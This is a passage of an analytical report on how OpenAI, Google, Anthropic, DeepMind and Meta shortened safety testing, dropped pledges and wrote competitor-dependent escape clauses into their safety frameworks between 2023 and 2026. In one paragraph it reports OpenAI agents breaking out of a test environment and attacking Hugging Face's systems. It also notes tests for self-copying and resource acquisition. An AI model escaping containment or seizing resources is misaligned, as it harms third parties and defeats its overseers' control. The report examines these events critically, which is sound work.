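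The first detailed claim that OpenAI had hurried its tests concerned GPT-4o, which it launched on 13 May 2024. Two months later the Washington Post reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that safety staff had felt pressured to fit a new set of tests for catastrophic risk into about a week. Managers had planned the launch party before they knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

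The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI's executives had wanted to launch before Google's annual developer conference, which was due to open on 14 May. If so, the testers' deadline depended on a rival's publicity schedule. Launching a week later might have brought OpenAI less press coverage, but it would probably not have harmed its mission.

Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on keeping powerful AI under human control, resigned the same week. He said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Windows Central connected his complaint with the next report on testing. Leike spoke under his own name and from experience inside the company, but he was describing its priorities in general and did not say how long anyone had tested GPT-4o.

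In April 2025, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* that staff and outside groups now had just days to test OpenAI's models, down from months, according to eight people familiar with the models. Some of them also complained that OpenAI had tested earlier versions of its models and not the ones it released. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* quotes a current tester: "This is when we should be more cautious, not less". It also repeats the comparison with GPT-4, which testers had six months to test.

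Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient and that the versions it tested were essentially the same as those it launched.

Eight sources make it likely that testers had less time, but they do not establish how much less safe the models were. The six months for GPT-4 covered work to make the model safer and easier to use as well as testing. Some checks that people once did by hand can now be automated and finished in an afternoon. Testing a version earlier than the one released was also not new. In 2023 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether an earlier version of GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources, and OpenAI acknowledged that the final version was better at some relevant tasks.

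*OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025) reports that, according to a person who had worked on GPT-4, some of the model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. A week-long test would presumably have missed them, which supports the testers. Testers who know what to look for can work faster the second time, but automated tests are least useful for dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

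The evidence about motive is weaker. The sources blamed competition, a natural explanation since OpenAI was trying to release models faster than Google, Meta and Musk's company xAI. But nobody has published a document in which OpenAI's managers cite a particular rival as the reason for a shorter test. The company also hadn't promised a minimum number of days. In 2023 it had joined other AI companies in promising the White House that it would test its systems before release, and a one-week test satisfies the wording of that promise. Testing GPT-4 for six months was a practice rather than a commitment, so it was much easier to abandon quietly.

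Missing safety reports are easier to verify, because anyone can check whether a report was published when the model was released. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. It also describes a policy, published that month, that allowed OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable ones. In August, British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over its late safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro (Nolan, 2025). Google DeepMind said it was keeping its public commitments.

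By late 2026 OpenAI no longer decided alone when it could release some models. In July it released GPT-5.6 after a review by the Trump administration. It was the first American frontier model to go through such a process, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI also paused some training that summer, after a group of its AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Fortune, 2026). Since a model can now do damage during testing, before any release, the number of days between the end of training and launch is a less complete measure of caution than it was for GPT-4.

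### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

Google's pledge was public, written and specific. It dated from 2018, when Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the US Department of Defense analyse images with AI. Google did not renew the contract, and it published AI principles. In these, it promised not to work on weapons, or on anything else meant or used mainly to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Newsio (2025) reproduces both passages.

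On 4 February 2025 Google removed its weapons pledge. In *Responsible AI*, a post that Hassabis co-wrote, the company pointed to "a global competition taking place for AI leadership within an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape" and said it believed that "democracies should lead in AI development". It also gave reasons unrelated to competition: AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and governments and international bodies had published standards that did not exist in 2018.

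Google replaced the pledge with three broad aims: bold innovation, responsible development and collaborative progress. It says it will stay consistent with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" and will assess whether the benefits of a project "substantially outweigh potential risks". The 2018 principles had used a similar test for other risky projects, and Google now applies it to weapons and surveillance too. An employee who objects to a weapons contract can no longer point to a sentence that forbids it, and instead has to persuade managers that they have weighed the benefits wrongly. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), a statement by an American privacy group, criticised the new language as vague for this reason.

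Google did not name a competitor, estimate a gap or explain how the pledge was holding it back. It could reasonably have argued that China was close, since DeepSeek had released R1 two weeks earlier. But the pledge did not restrict general models like Gemini, which competed with DeepSeek's, so Google could have kept the pledge without changing how it trained them.

The pledge kept Google out of some defence work. A defender of the change would say that the armed forces of democratic countries need good AI, that few companies can supply it, and that refusing to help would leave them weaker than their opponents. This is a serious argument, and stronger than the one about leadership in general, but it was weaker in 2025 than it would have been in 2018 because OpenAI and Anthropic had both begun to work with defence contractors in late 2024. If other American companies can do the work, Google's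 refusal harms the country less, although Google itself loses more by refusing.

The same defence does not apply to surveillance. Google had promised only to avoid surveillance that broke internationally accepted norms, and a company that wants democracies to lead because they respect human rights has no obvious need to drop that promise. Google could have kept it while allowing weapons work for democratic governments under stated conditions.

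The revised principles are still in force. In its report on responsible AI, Google (2026) says that they guide its work and that it updated them to reflect its latest understanding of the technology's opportunities and risks. Some of its researchers remain unconvinced, and by August 2026 Google was again facing a revolt by DeepMind staff over the company's defence work.

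## 2018–2026: OpenAI's promise to assist a rival, and its restructuring

In April 2018, two months after Musk left its board, OpenAI promised that if a careful rival came close to building AGI first, it would stop racing and help that rival, which is the opposite of what urgency claims are usually used to justify.

The promise, known here as the *stop-and-assist clause*, appears in OpenAI's Charter, which sets out the principles OpenAI would follow in pursuing its mission. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI before it did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would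 work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

Suppose one lab is two months ahead of the second and eight months ahead of the third. It can spend two months on extra safety work before anyone catches up. If the second lab stops competing and helps the leader, the leader has eight months, plus the second lab's researchers and computers. If the third lab is also only two months behind, the leader gains no time. The promise therefore helps most when two labs are well ahead of everyone else.

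The clause covers a close rival that is careful, whereas the usual urgency claim is that a close rival would do worse with the technology. OpenAI made no promise about a careless rival, and it wrote elsewhere in the Charter that it had to be "on the cutting edge" to have any influence. Anyone at OpenAI who wanted to keep competing would only have to conclude that the rival could not be trusted. In 2018 the obvious rival was DeepMind, which several of OpenAI's founders already distrusted.

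### What counts as close

OpenAI did not say who would judge whether a project was value-aligned. If a stated purpose is enough, OpenAI's main competitors qualify. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, quotes Google DeepMind's mission to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity" and a very similar sentence from Anthropic's founding documents. But she argues that all these companies favour money when it conflicts with their mission. On that view, perhaps none of them, including OpenAI, is value-aligned.

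The two-year trigger is less precise than it looks. A forecaster who gives a rival a 30 per cent chance of success each year gets 51 per cent over two years, which meets the trigger, while 28 per cent a year gives 48 per cent, which does not. Nobody can forecast AGI to within two percentage points. The trigger also applies to a single project, so if three careful rivals each had an independent 40 per cent chance over two years, none would meet it, although the chance that at least one would succeed is 78 per cent.

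"Close" can also mean close to AGI or close to OpenAI. The trigger measures closeness to AGI, but the promise applies to a project that might get there "before we do". If OpenAI expected to build AGI in one year and a rival in 18 months, the rival would probably meet the trigger while still behind OpenAI.

In March 2026 critics argued that a rival had already met the condition, and the evidence for that view has since grown. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that has campaigned over OpenAI's structure, reports that Altman told *Time* that August that he expected OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If he was right, a company a year behind OpenAI had a good chance of building AGI within two years. Anthropic was probably less than a year behind, and Google was by then struggling to keep pace with Anthropic.

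The clause is loose enough that OpenAI could reply that it expects to be first, that Anthropic is not value-aligned, or that the words "typical" and "might" make the two-year figure only an example. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had given little public indication of how it now regards the promise.

### The December 2024 case for ordinary shares

Since 2019 OpenAI had raised money through its capped-profit company. In late 2024 it raised another $6.6 billion. According to *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*, that money would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more traditional company, in which investors could own shares with no cap on their profits.

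On 27 December OpenAI (2024) argued for a new structure, writing that the hundreds of billions of dollars major companies were investing showed "what it will really take for OpenAI to continue pursuing the mission". It said that investors wanted to help, but at this scale they "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness", meaning ordinary shares, whose owners gain in proportion to any rise in the company's value. OpenAI planned to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would own some of the shares and pursue charitable work in health care, education and science.

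OpenAI's statements about its competitors' spending were true and easy to check, but it did not say that any of them was ahead or estimate a gap. In the same post, it presented the "vibrant competition" in AI as a result of its own leadership, which could "inspire other organizations to advance the mission too". If OpenAI believed its rivals were advancing its mission, it had less reason to fear losing to them.

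OpenAI was more specific about capital. Fortune (2024) reported that the structure and the cap on profits might have put off some investors, and the condition on the $6.6 billion shows that those who invested wanted a change. However, OpenAI had recently agreed to that condition, so some of the pressure came from a contract it had signed itself.

According to The News International, Anthropic and xAI had structures similar to the one OpenAI proposed and had just raised $4 billion and about $6 billion respectively. An investor choosing among the three could get uncapped shares from OpenAI's rivals. That is a good argument for removing OpenAI's cap but a weaker one for ending the nonprofit's control, although investors who remembered the board dismissing Altman in 2023 may well have wanted that too.

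### The retreat on nonprofit control

State attorneys general supervise charities. Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, had begun reviewing its restructuring plans in October 2024. She worked with Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Under Delaware law, Jennings represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity.

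In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes this to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. Jennings's office had an interest in taking credit, but OpenAI also later said that it had made several changes because of its discussions with the attorneys general. It did not concede that its original plan was unlawful. In a letter to Bonta in May, OpenAI (2025) rejected a petition against its plans and said that it "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations".

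The retreat provides a rare test of whether OpenAI needed to end the nonprofit's control to raise money. It had proposed doing so as part of a fundraising plan, then raised the money with the nonprofit still in control. SoftBank, a Japanese conglomerate, completed a $41 billion investment in December 2025, according to Ebrahim, and OpenAI raised $122 billion more in March 2026. Investors evidently accepted a nonprofit in charge, though one with less power than before. There was no similar test of whether OpenAI needed to remove the profit caps, because it did remove them.

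OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the board's chair, wrote that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". He did not mention competitors. OpenAI had also cited the need for capital in an earlier statement. Although it had cited rivals' spending when it introduced the plan, it relied on its need for money to justify completing it.

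Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the old structure with the original plan and the outcome. The main differences are these:

| | 2019–2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's power | managed the company | that of a minority shareholder | appoints directors and approves safety decisions |
| Mission before profit | always | no | in safety and security decisions |
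| Caps on investors' profits | yes | not mentioned | none |
| Control of AGI once built | reserved for the nonprofit | not mentioned | not reserved |
| Nonprofit's stake | about 2 per cent, and all profits above the caps | reportedly $30 billion | 26 per cent, about $130 billion |
| Stop-and-assist clause | yes | not mentioned | yes, in the Charter |

The loss of the caps matters most if OpenAI becomes extraordinarily valuable. The nonprofit now gets 26 cents of each dollar of profit above the old caps instead of the whole dollar, and will get less as the company issues new shares. OpenAI also gave the nonprofit a warrant, a right to additional shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, but Not For Private Gain could not value it because OpenAI had not disclosed the terms. If AGI turns out to be less lucrative, the nonprofit is probably better off than before. By the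 end of 2025 its stake, including rights to further shares, was worth about $167 billion, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

### What the attorneys general obtained

The two attorneys general agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for 20 concessions, by the coalition's count. OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) sets out most of the details. Neither party can end the memorandum alone, and a San Francisco court can settle disputes about it, so it is much harder to abandon than a promise made in a blog post.

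When directors of the new company decide on safety and security, they must consider only the mission and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or ...". The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk and can halt a release, even if the model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee has formally asked for delays twice. Its chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's.

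The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors. It can also remove them, though shareholders can remove up to a third of the board in a year by a two-thirds vote. OpenAI must give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change in the company's mission or control. The company must also report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

Under the rule about safety decisions, a director may not argue for a shorter test on commercial grounds, such as the risk of losing customers to Google, but may still argue that Google would build AGI first and handle it badly, because that claim is about the mission. This is the version of the urgency argument that people find most persuasive. The rule applies only to decisions that count as safety or security, and OpenAI has not said publicly where it draws that line.

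The warrant may weaken the committee's independence too. Not For Private Gain points out that a nonprofit that gains more shares if the share price rises tenfold has a reason to favour speed, which could bias the committee's judgement about releases. The incentive is real but fairly remote, since the committee members do not own the shares and the deadline is 15 years away.

### The mission in OpenAI's tax filings

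The memorandum protects the mission, so its wording matters. American charities describe their mission in annual tax returns, and the tax authority can use the description to judge whether they deserve their exemption. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, collected OpenAI's wording for each year from 2016 to 2024:

| Tax year | Wording or change |
|---|---|
| 2016 | OpenAI aims to benefit "humanity as a whole, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It wants to help the world build safe AI and to share its plans openly. |
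| 2018 | It drops the sentence about sharing plans. |
| 2020 | "Humanity as a whole" becomes "humanity". |
| 2021 | OpenAI will "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" itself, where before it wanted to help the world build it. |
| 2022 | It adds "safely", so that its AI "safely benefits humanity". |
| 2024 | The whole text becomes "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". |

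The wording did not change in the other three years. Willison's texts show that OpenAI added "safely" only in 2022, although Fortune (2026) reported that the word had appeared in every filing before the latest one. The versions before 2022 did mention safe AI, so the 2024 filing was still the first not to mention safety. OpenAI also kept describing itself as unconstrained by financial return in its filings for 2019 to 2023, while the company it controlled was raising billions from investors.

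Ebrahim noticed the deletion after OpenAI published the form in November 2025. The timing fits his view that profit now comes first, but OpenAI had used almost the same wording as the new sentence in its 2018 Charter, and it says it rephrased its mission that way when it set up the capped-profit company. The 2024 form brought the tax return into line with that earlier wording. OpenAI may have wanted to tidy up before the restructuring, or to remove phrases that would embarrass a company selling ordinary shares. The filings give no reason for the change and do not mention a competitor.

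Ebrahim's other argument, which is harder to answer, is that it will be difficult to hold directors to account for neglecting safety if the mission does not mention it. The attorneys general partly remedied this by making the mission the only consideration in safety decisions. The Delaware Department of Justice also describes the mission as including "the safe development and distribution of such technology", so Jennings at least would probably not accept that the mission no longer includes safety.

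### Which text governs now

On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published five new principles. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that AI would give people more "capability and agency" but that a good outcome was not guaranteed. He worried about a few companies controlling superintelligence, and wanted power to be spread widely. In *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, Desmarais (2026) compared the principles with the Charter and found that the new text omits the promise to stop competing and help another project.

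The closest replacement is OpenAI's expectation that it may need to work with governments and other AGI projects to "sufficiently solve serious alignment, safety or societal problems before proceeding further". That could lead to a joint pause, but it does not oblige OpenAI to help a rival finish first. Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) found that the emphasis had moved from the long-term risks of AGI to questions about power and prosperity today.

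Neither article reports an explanation for the omission. Altman had given a possible one on his blog that month, comparing AGI to a "ring of power" and saying the solution was "for no one to have the ring". If several companies are near AGI, combining two of them would concentrate power, which OpenAI must also avoid under the Charter. This is a reasonable objection to the clause, but Altman could have made it openly and withdrawn the promise, and OpenAI has not done so.

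Under the fifth principle, adaptability, OpenAI expressly reserves the right to change course, according to The Decoder. The principle resembles an escape clause that OpenAI can use without waiting for any stated condition. However, Altman promised to be transparent about when and how the principles change.

The old Charter, whose text Willison traced back unchanged to at least March 2019, was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, although on 3 June OpenAI (2026) wrote that its work "is guided by five core principles", meaning the new ones. In September, Not For Private Gain confirmed that the Charter still contained the clause.

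The agreements with the attorneys general favour the Charter over the principles of April 2026, which neither agreement mentions. OpenAI cannot change either agreement by posting a new document. Jennings announced that the company would use the Charter's principles to carry out the mission, and a lawyer in her office called this "one of the key concessions that we got". Not For Private Gain describes this commitment as a requirement to adopt the Charter. Under the weaker California wording, the company "will publish" the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission".

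The Charter, including the clause, still formally governs, but it has less legal force than before. Not For Private Gain explained in 2025 that, under the old structure, the company's operating agreement required it to put the mission and the Charter above everything else. The clause would bind the new company in the same way only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it is not. The California memorandum also has no rule about amending the Charter. Bonta could object if OpenAI took the Charter down, but if OpenAI edited it and left it online, he would have to argue that the memorandum refers to the October 2025 text.

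OpenAI's first annual report on its mission would be the natural place to state whether the promise still holds. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to do that, and to describe what preparations it has made to keep the promise. OpenAI had not published the report by September 2026, and it does not seem to have appeared since. It was due around the end of October, a year after the restructuring.

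## 2023–2026: safety policies that depend on what competitors do

OpenAI promised in 2018 to stop competing if a careful rival came close to AGI first. Where the safety policies that AI companies began to publish in 2023 take rivals into account, they more often let a company relax its own safeguards if another company pushes ahead without good ones.

A *safety framework* is a company's published policy linking dangerous capabilities in its models to required safeguards. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies had followed by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI. Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have drawn on these frameworks.

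The original policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model could help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic had to protect it better against misuse and theft. Anthropic called each set of protections an AI Safety Level, or ASL. Under ASL-3, which it first applied in May 2025, separate programs called classifiers screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous material. Anthropic (2026) explains that it left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined because they concerned models several generations away. If a model was about to reach a new level before the protections were ready, Anthropic would pause.

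### From "extreme emergency" to "on track"

The idea behind these safety policies included an escape clause from the start. Karnofsky developed the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and his *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reproduces the clause METR suggested. The clause would let a company keep building more capable models if it found the risks from other developers unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The company would then have to tell its employees, its board and the government that it was using the clause and that its own work was no longer safe, which few executives would want to admit on weak evidence.

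Anthropic's first clause was also narrow, and losing ground to Google or OpenAI would not have triggered it. Williams and Freund quote it as applying only in an "extreme emergency", such as a "clearly bad actor" developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and where AI would help prevent the catastrophe.

In October 2024 Anthropic broadened the clause, which it placed in a footnote. It said it might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of its capability thresholds, or was "on track to imminently pass" one, without equivalent protections. If it did so, Anthropic would also invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. The clause no longer required a malicious rival or an imminent catastrophe. Anthropic could also act on a forecast, and it did not say how many months counted as imminent.

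Anthropic also loosened other parts of the policy little by little without mentioning competitors, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). In the first year it finished one round of tests three days late, and it then extended the permitted interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushing testers. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one. Two months later, as it was about to apply ASL-3, it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic gave practical reasons for all of these changes, and some of the reasons were good.

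### The end of the implied pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic moved several of the strongest measures into the second group, including security good enough to stop governments from stealing a model. It wrote of these recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also stopped describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, language that had implied a pause.

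Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to begin with strong future protections, which it could lower if its rivals had none. With this change, it begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high either. Second, governments had shifted their focus from safety to competitiveness. Third, the highest protections might be impossible for one company to achieve, since the research institute RAND had judged its own strictest security standard "currently not possible".

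A company that cannot secure a model, or cannot tell whether it is dangerous, could pause until it can, so these difficulties do not by themselves explain why Anthropic should give up its promise to do so. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while competitors continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

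Anthropic's concession that this situation "has not yet arisen" remains in version 3.4, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December. Kaplan's remark to TIME about competitors "blazing ahead" made the problem sound more immediate. Both statements can be true, because rivals can move fast before anyone has paused. But the situation Anthropic fears can arise only after some developer pauses, so Anthropic was predicting effects of a pause that it had not observed.

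There was also little public evidence that Anthropic's main rivals were much less careful. In its announcement, the company said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks and that some companies had bioweapon classifiers like its own. It did not name a careless rival or estimate a gap. Karnofsky wrote that some companies "not terribly far behind the frontier" would treat a pause as an opportunity, but he preferred not to name them.

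The timing of the rewrite invites suspicion. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not fully do the work of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that this ability was becoming harder to rule out. If a model had crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Version 3.0 dropped both the threshold and the obligation. However, Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite since February 2025, and Anthropic had published a report on Opus 4.6's potential for sabotage even though the policy did not require one.

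### Three promises about competitors

Anthropic kept some promises to delay but made them depend on its competitors. Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out three scenarios:

| Scenario | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a "highly capable" model, when Anthropic has one or is about to | to delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
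| Competitors have strong safety measures | strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | to match or exceed their protections, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | strong evidence that it reduces risk significantly more and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor | to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

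A highly capable model is one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. Models cross it if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if automation plausibly helps to double the pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, a year of ordinary progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, so a year at double the pace is equivalent to two ninefold increases, or an 81-fold increase.

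The scenarios leave out what may be the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless or too secretive to assess. The promise to match careful competitors applies only if *all* of them are careful, so a single opaque rival could release Anthropic from it. Suppose Anthropic had four close competitors and was 90 per cent sure that each was careful, with independent doubts about each. It would then be only about 66 per cent sure that all four were careful, which is not strong evidence.

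Karnofsky describes the appendix as a signal of intentions and thinks that both its benefits and its downsides are "pretty low". Since April 2026 Anthropic has also stated explicitly that it may pause in other circumstances. In November it announced a six-week delay to its next model (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

### OpenAI's four conditions

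OpenAI added its own escape clause in April 2025, when it revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The clause concerns *frontier developers*, companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability. If another frontier developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce what it requires of itself, but it must first:

1. rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed;
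2. say publicly that it is making an adjustment;
3. assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
4. keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The clause depends on a release, so OpenAI cannot use it merely because it expects a rival to catch up. A release is fairly easy to check if the rival publishes the model's weights, since anyone can then test the model. Checking is harder if the rival sells access to the model but says little about how it monitors users.

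The fourth condition would still allow OpenAI to weaken its safeguards substantially. Suppose they stop 95 of every 100 dangerous requests and a careless rival's stop 40. OpenAI could let its own fall to 45 and still be more protective. The third condition should prevent this, but OpenAI itself assesses how much risk a change adds, and a change that adds little risk at one company could add much more if several companies made it in turn.

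Google DeepMind's version is looser. In a revised framework published on 4 February 2025, the day Google removed its weapons pledge, DeepMind described its safeguards as recommendations for the industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It set no standard of evidence for using this exception and did not promise to announce when it was relying on it. DeepMind made its safeguards conditional in this way a year before Anthropic did, but received much less attention.

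In Meta's framework, also from February 2025, the company promised to stop developing a model only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a competitor's product already gave an attacker the same help, Meta could argue that its own model did not meet this condition. The framework had no separate clause about competitors, but this wording could let Meta continue development without announcing an exception.

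No company is publicly known to have invoked any of these clauses. Anthropic ended its implied promise to pause by rewriting its policy rather than using its 2024 clause, which would have required it to identify a rival at or near a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Under Anthropic's current rules, the board must approve policy changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. The conditions in an escape clause do little to restrain a company that can change the rest of the policy without meeting them.

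Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic needed the clause. He decided against it because he thought other companies would conclude that they could drop such commitments without causing alarm as soon as keeping them became inconvenient. Other companies could draw much the same conclusion from the rewrite, although Anthropic explained it openly and before a crisis. Karnofsky also disputes that Anthropic can revise the policy whenever it likes, since this revision took about a year of effort.

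### Who has to prove what

The clauses differ most in what happens when the evidence is unclear:

| Policy | Normal rule | What the company must show | If it cannot show this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | adequate safeguards or a pause | an extreme emergency | the rule stands |
| Anthropic, 2024 | adequate safeguards or a pause | a rival at or near a threshold without equivalent safeguards | the rule stands |
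| OpenAI, 2025 | the safeguards in its framework | its four conditions | the rule stands |
| Anthropic, 2026, when in the lead | no duty to delay | no rival will soon have a highly capable model | it need not delay |

Suppose Calder, the invented lab, thinks there is an even chance that its competitor Vantry will match its most dangerous model within six months. Under a rule like OpenAI's, Calder must keep its safeguards because Vantry has released nothing. Under a rule like Anthropic's, Calder would have no duty to delay because it lacks clear evidence that Vantry is far behind.

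Evidence about competitors is usually unclear. Karnofsky says it is very hard for Anthropic to know how well its rivals manage risk and, to a significant extent, how capable their models are, especially those still in training or used only internally. If Anthropic could reach a firm conclusion in one case out of five, the default would apply in the other four.

Anthropic also needs less evidence to leave its first scenario than to enter it. The duty to delay begins only when Anthropic has "clear evidence" that no competitor is near, but it ends when Anthropic "no longer" believes it has a significant lead, so a rumour about a rival's training run could be enough to end it.

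Karnofsky defends this caution about making promises, arguing that if Anthropic had to pause whenever it lacked evidence about its competitors, it might have to make a large sacrifice that nobody thought was good for the company or the world. That is a fair objection to an automatic pause, but it does not rule out a milder rule requiring Anthropic to publish its evidence that a rival was close before going ahead.

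Anthropic has accepted something like this for one kind of decision. The rule applies only when Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that it adds little to that risk. It must then report what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards, and how the comparison affected its decision. If the argument plays a major role, both the board and the Trust must approve the report. Normally the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy can approve it by themselves.

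On 9 November 2026, Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the company's threshold for automated AI research. The next day, in a filing made as it prepared to sell shares to the public, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the expected course of the company's research.

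Anthropic may therefore be about to develop a highly capable model, in which case its duty to delay depends on its rivals. OpenAI and Google also train models at the frontier, so Anthropic would struggle to find clear evidence that neither will soon develop one too, and without that evidence it would have no duty to delay. If Anthropic instead had to show that a rival was close, it could perhaps do so for OpenAI and still avoid a delay, but it would have to publish its reasons. In the filing, Anthropic said that it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold. It does not appear to have said since which of the scenarios applies, if any.

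### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky works for Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, so he is not a neutral judge. But his account is fuller than the company's, and parts of it are unflattering to Anthropic.

He mainly argues that the old policy was badly designed. He thinks a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable, like the ASL-3 protections against *jailbreaks*, which are ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Resisting jailbreaks required work from many departments with other priorities, and he believes they would not have done it without the policy.

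People generally understood the next levels, ASL-4 and ASL-5, to require protection against theft by governments, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable probability that its models would need this within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to be ready in time except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. Staff could either attempt projects that were unlikely to succeed or make small improvements and hope that the deadline would move.

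He also says the incentives were distorted, because declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher lines would have forced Anthropic to stop or slow down. That would have badly hurt the company with, he thought, little benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models were less capable or safeguards more adequate than they were. He does not think this pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable calls.

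This is the best argument for the change, and it is credible because it exposes a weakness in Anthropic's own judgements. But it is at least as good an argument for outside assessment as for dropping the pause. If independent experts decided whether a model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic could keep the commitment without having to assess its own models. Karnofsky objects that few organisations are both qualified and free of ties to Anthropic, and that the company would have little recourse against an unfair reviewer because it could not argue about secret details in public.

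He also does not believe that any frontier developer would slow down significantly on its own to keep such a commitment, so he sees little harm in admitting that. This forecast may well be right, but it is weaker as a justification, because Anthropic's own leaders would decide whether Anthropic slows down.

In the policy, Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which companies might all be careful if each could rely on the others to do the same. Karnofsky disagrees with this explanation because he believes some rivals would speed up no matter what Anthropic promised. He expects that a pause would make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and help those rivals raise money and recruit. He can imagine circumstances that would justify a pause, but does not trust himself to define them in advance.

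He also does not give competitors as his main reason. He says learning from design flaws came "first and foremost", and that neither a high level of present risk nor a recent loss of hope in regulation prompted the change. He thinks both his account and the company's are honest, because people at Anthropic had different ideas of what the original policy was for. If he is right about the order of his reasons, the policy's chief author might have wanted much of the rewrite even if competitors had been weaker.

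### What staff had said about the old policy

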